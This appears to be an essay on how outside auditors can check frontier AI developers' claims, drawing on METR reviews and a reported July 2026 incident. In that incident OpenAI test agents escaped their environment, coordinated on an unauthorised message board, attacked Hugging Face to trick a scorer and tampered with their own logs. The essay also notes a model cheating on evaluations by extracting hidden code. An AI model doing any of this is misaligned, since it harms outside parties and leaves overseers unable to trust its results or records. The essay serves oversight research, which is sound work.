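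METR carried out that exercise in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. It now proposes a fuller arrangement in which developers would help it produce and publish evidence on set questions. One question in METR's outline is whether training may be suppressing signs of worse behaviour than anyone has seen. An outsider could hardly answer that without asking the people who ran the training or reading their records.

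*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with contributors from METR and more than 20 other organisations, calls for third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices. Auditors can't observe these practices by prompting a model, so they have to read the records the practices leave, watch them being carried out or talk to the people who follow them.

SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. These developers will no longer be able to refuse an audit, but how much auditors learn will depend on whether they can choose whom to interview, check the answers against internal records and publish their conclusions without the company's approval. In METR's reviews, the freedom to publish without approval depended on the company's goodwill.

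### Which answers can an outsider check?

The answers that METR and others have collected differ in what it would take to show that one was wrong.

| Where an outsider could check | Examples of answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In the system's behaviour | Testers can see the model's full reasoning. The model can't reliably finish a certain kind of task. | The model may cheat, or behave differently when it recognises a test. |
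| Only in logs, code or weights (the numbers inside the model) | Training put no pressure on the chain of thought. Staff do not rely on the model for critical safety work. | The developer controls the records and decides which to show. |
| Nowhere | Nobody knows of anything else that matters. An engineer chose a threshold for the reason he now gives. | No record exists that could confirm the answer. |

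Answers about a model's behaviour can be hard to check, even though they look the easiest, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

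METR estimated that OpenAI's Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. Although METR had access to the model, its reasoning and a large set of tasks, it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If OpenAI had stated a time horizon for Sol, METR could not have said with much confidence whether it was right.

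Whether an auditor can check the second kind of answer depends on his access. Anthropic gave METR its estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 and explained the method, but METR could not directly verify the figure and had to take the company's word for it. An auditor with the training logs could have recalculated it. An auditor with the weights, or with the developer's help, could also train a copy of the model further to test for hidden abilities. METR recommended an experiment of this kind to find out how well Opus 4.6 could disguise its reasoning.

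Many important answers in this group are negative, such as "we have found no concerning incidents". Their value depends on how hard anyone looked. METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. In 2026, when Anthropic was monitoring 10% of the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, METR urged the company to monitor nearly all of it. An auditor who is told there were no incidents should ask what share of activity was monitored and whether the monitoring catches known examples.

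A check can sometimes disprove an answer in the third group but can never confirm it. If an engineer says he chose a threshold because of a certain test, but the log shows the test ran a week after the choice, he is mistaken about his reason. If the test ran a week before, he may be right, but he may also have chosen the threshold for another reason and remembered the test later. Similarly, one old message can disprove the claim that nobody knew about a fault, but checking more messages can never prove it.

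Anthropic's explanation is that the five employees had a different threshold in mind when they first answered, and this may well be right. But by the time anyone asked what they had meant, they knew what the company was trying to rule out, and no record of their earlier thinking existed.

An auditor should still collect such answers, because a stated reason may lead to a document that nobody has mentioned. But he should record them as testimony and not rely on them to conclude that a system is safe. A developer can make this group smaller in future by having engineers write down their reasons when they make decisions.

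### An attack that its developer missed

Sometimes a developer's account is incomplete because nobody at the company knows what happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI knowing about it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

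Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Even an auditor with excellent rapport who interviewed the research staff on 17 July would have received sincere but false assurances.

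OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' actions from 7 to 13 July. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged for them to talk to staff. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents then took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that previous accounts had suggested one or two attackers.

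The investigators also corrected the usual explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the agents a series of cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible. Forlini explains that the agents broke in mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. Journalists commonly reported that the agents did it to steal the answers, but they already had a way to produce an answer to any of the problems.

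No engineer could have told an interviewer this, because the only account of the agents' reasons was in the transcripts. But transcripts can be unreliable too, because the agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. An investigator who relies on logs needs to know which ones an agent could have altered, and whether the company keeps a separate copy that agents can't reach. The engineers who built the logging system are the obvious people to ask.

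OpenAI's own report, which Forlini compares with the outside one, omits the prompt that its researchers gave the agents, and this may matter. METR tested Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and thought that the exact wording of instructions could affect how often a model cheated. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's instructions contributed to the attack. People at the company could have supplied the prompt in a minute, though not the agents' motives.

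### Would direct study make interviews unnecessary?

The attack on Hugging Face suggests an argument for giving up interviews. People care about what an AI system does and might do, and the evidence for that is in the model, its code and its logs, regardless of what its engineers remember. Engineers can also be mistaken, loyal to their employer or unaware of what happened. An investigator who can study the system itself therefore seems to gain nothing by asking them.

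Tests with planted faults give this view some support. Researchers trained a model on false documents describing invented flaws in how developers reward their models, to give it a hidden bad habit. Human and AI auditors, some with access to the training data, found the habit without needing an engineer to disclose it. METR was not much impressed by the result, because the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, while a serious fault might be rare or subtle.

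Researchers can also study a model directly when its developer won't answer questions. Of the 15 evaluations that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, three had no company involvement, and all three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek or the Qwen family. METR could measure what those models did, but it had no answers from their developers about training to compare with the results.

An investigator can't examine everything, and people who worked on a system can say where to begin. METR's question about the chain of thought led Anthropic to re-examine its own training, and METR's questions about the scan revealed the 4% of tasks that the scan had missed. In the Marshalls, Korent Joel likewise guided the researchers to the places where they lowered their buoy.

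This reply needs a qualification, because the staff's initial answer in the first of those cases was wrong. Anthropic corrected it by investigating, rather than from memory, after METR asked a more precise question. The exchange was useful because it prompted the investigation that provided the evidence. METR might have recorded "negligible" if it had relied on the interview alone, but it might never have looked for this kind of pressure if it had only received a mass of training records.

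Interviews can also reveal that a direct study's scope is wrong. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to transcripts from seven days in July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. Those transcripts might not show what the investigators were missing. An engineer who had seen odd behaviour in June could have told them which other transcripts to request.

There is less reason to interview developers as AI agents do more of the work and leave transcripts that other AI models can search. But someone must still decide what counts as suspicious and explain why a result that looks strange is normal, or the reverse.

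No published comparison shows how much interviews help an investigator who already has good access. Researchers could find out by planting a subtle fault in a model and giving several teams the same logs, code and weights. Half the teams could also question engineers who had worked on the model but didn't know about the fault. If those teams found the fault neither more often nor sooner, auditors would have good reason to spend their time on the records instead.
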